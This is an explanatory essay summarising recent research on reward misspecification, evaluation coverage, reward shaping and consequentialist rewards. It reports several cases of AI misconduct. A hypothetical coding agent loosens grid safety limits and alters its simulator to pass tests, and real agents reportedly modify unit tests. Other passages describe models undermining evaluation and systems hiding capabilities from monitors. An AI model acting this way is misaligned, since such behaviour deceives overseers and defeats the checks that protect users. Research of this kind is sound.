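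The result depends on evaluation leaving some dimensions out. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback. But one number can reflect many qualities, just as a shop can pay its manager according to total profit without a separate payment for each product. A score that weighted each quality exactly as the user does would cause no regret, though finding one may be impossible in practice.

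### More tools, more things to check

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as developers give models more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation budget that covers five dimensions per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage shrinks towards zero whenever the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

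Wang and Huang think evaluation budgets will nearly always grow this slowly, because adding a tool takes much less work than testing it with every existing tool. They also assume that a fixed share of pairs of tools interact. If each new tool interacted with only a few others, the number of dimensions would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grew in the same proportion could keep up.

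Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, because the evaluation might cover every interaction that could do serious harm and omit only unimportant ones. Wang and Huang claim that distortion grows with the uncovered share, but this relies on a relationship that their earlier result doesn't prove. The claim is at least testable, and they propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its performance on qualities that the evaluation omits.

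They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable model would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Better evaluation might then not help, because the model could undermine it faster than the developer improved it.

### Exaggerating the reward on purpose

Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from the model they started with, which keeps its writing fluent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under this penalty, a developer may do better by giving the model a reward that differs from the user's true preferences. The paper treats the problem as a leader–follower game, in which the developer announces a reward and the model responds.

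If the original model gives response y with probability p(y), the adjusted model's probability is proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, and β = 1. Using the user's own values as the reward raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, for an average of 1.69.

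An unlimited reward for neutral answers would do even better in this example, but real reward models contain errors, and a model pushed too far from its starting point may produce incoherent text that scores well. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore cap the reward at B. They prove that the best capped reward gives B to every response worth more than a threshold and 0 to every response worth less. The threshold is the average value of the adjusted model's responses. Making a response more likely raises this average if the response is worth more than the average and lowers it if it is worth less, so the developer should set each reward to either B or 0.

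The researchers tested a smoother version of this rule on two open models with about 8 billion parameters, using two sets of prompts. They applied it during text generation, without retraining the models. In all six comparisons, the average reward was between 0.10 and 0.32 higher than with the same method and unshaped rewards. In one comparison, for example, the score was 3.40 with the rule, 3.26 with unshaped rewards and 2.95 for the original model. GPT-4 judged the new responses at least as good as those produced with unshaped rewards in 67% of cases on average. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the new responses were better.

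One of the alternatives tested shows a mild form of reward hacking. Compared with no shaping, setting the threshold at the average value of the original model's responses raised the reward from 3.26 to 3.30. But the measure of variety in the text fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the measure of how closely responses matched their prompts fell from 0.66 to 0.63. Both were lower than for the original model. The paper's own threshold achieved a higher reward, 3.40, with almost no loss on either measure.

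### Rewarding outcomes alone

The penalty can interfere with a good reward, but it can also protect the designer from a bad one. Marklund and colleagues study rewards that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Marklund and colleagues compare this behaviour to recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, which are small checks for errors in code, to improve their benchmark scores.

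An incompetent agent couldn't do this, since its changes to the code would be rejected. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare two baselines. One is the best average result an agent can get without knowing the environment or the designer's wishes, as when an untrained robot falls over. The other is the result when an agent competently pursues a goal unrelated to those wishes, which they argue is much worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two.

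Let q be the average result of pursuing the best unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy reward must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and 1/p is roughly how many alternatives the designer has to identify in case the first ones are unattainable.

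With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them. Their conclusion that a safe reward is impractical therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare.

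The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that similar blackouts are bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical values, and argue that the number of groups a designer must cover could still be enormous. The extension still assumes that learning one group's value reveals nothing about another's.

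They also prove that even a very small amount of information can be useful if the agent optimises weakly enough. However small the limit on the number of bits, some proxy combined with a strong enough penalty for departing from uninformed behaviour gives a better result than that behaviour, provided the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. They see continual updating of the reward as another promising approach. It is also one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies.

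Updating gives a capable system a reason to consider what its present behaviour will reveal. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, points out that monitoring today may determine the permissions a system receives tomorrow. A system whose deployment depends on a score may therefore gain by hiding what it can do, like an efficient firm facing the ratchet effect.
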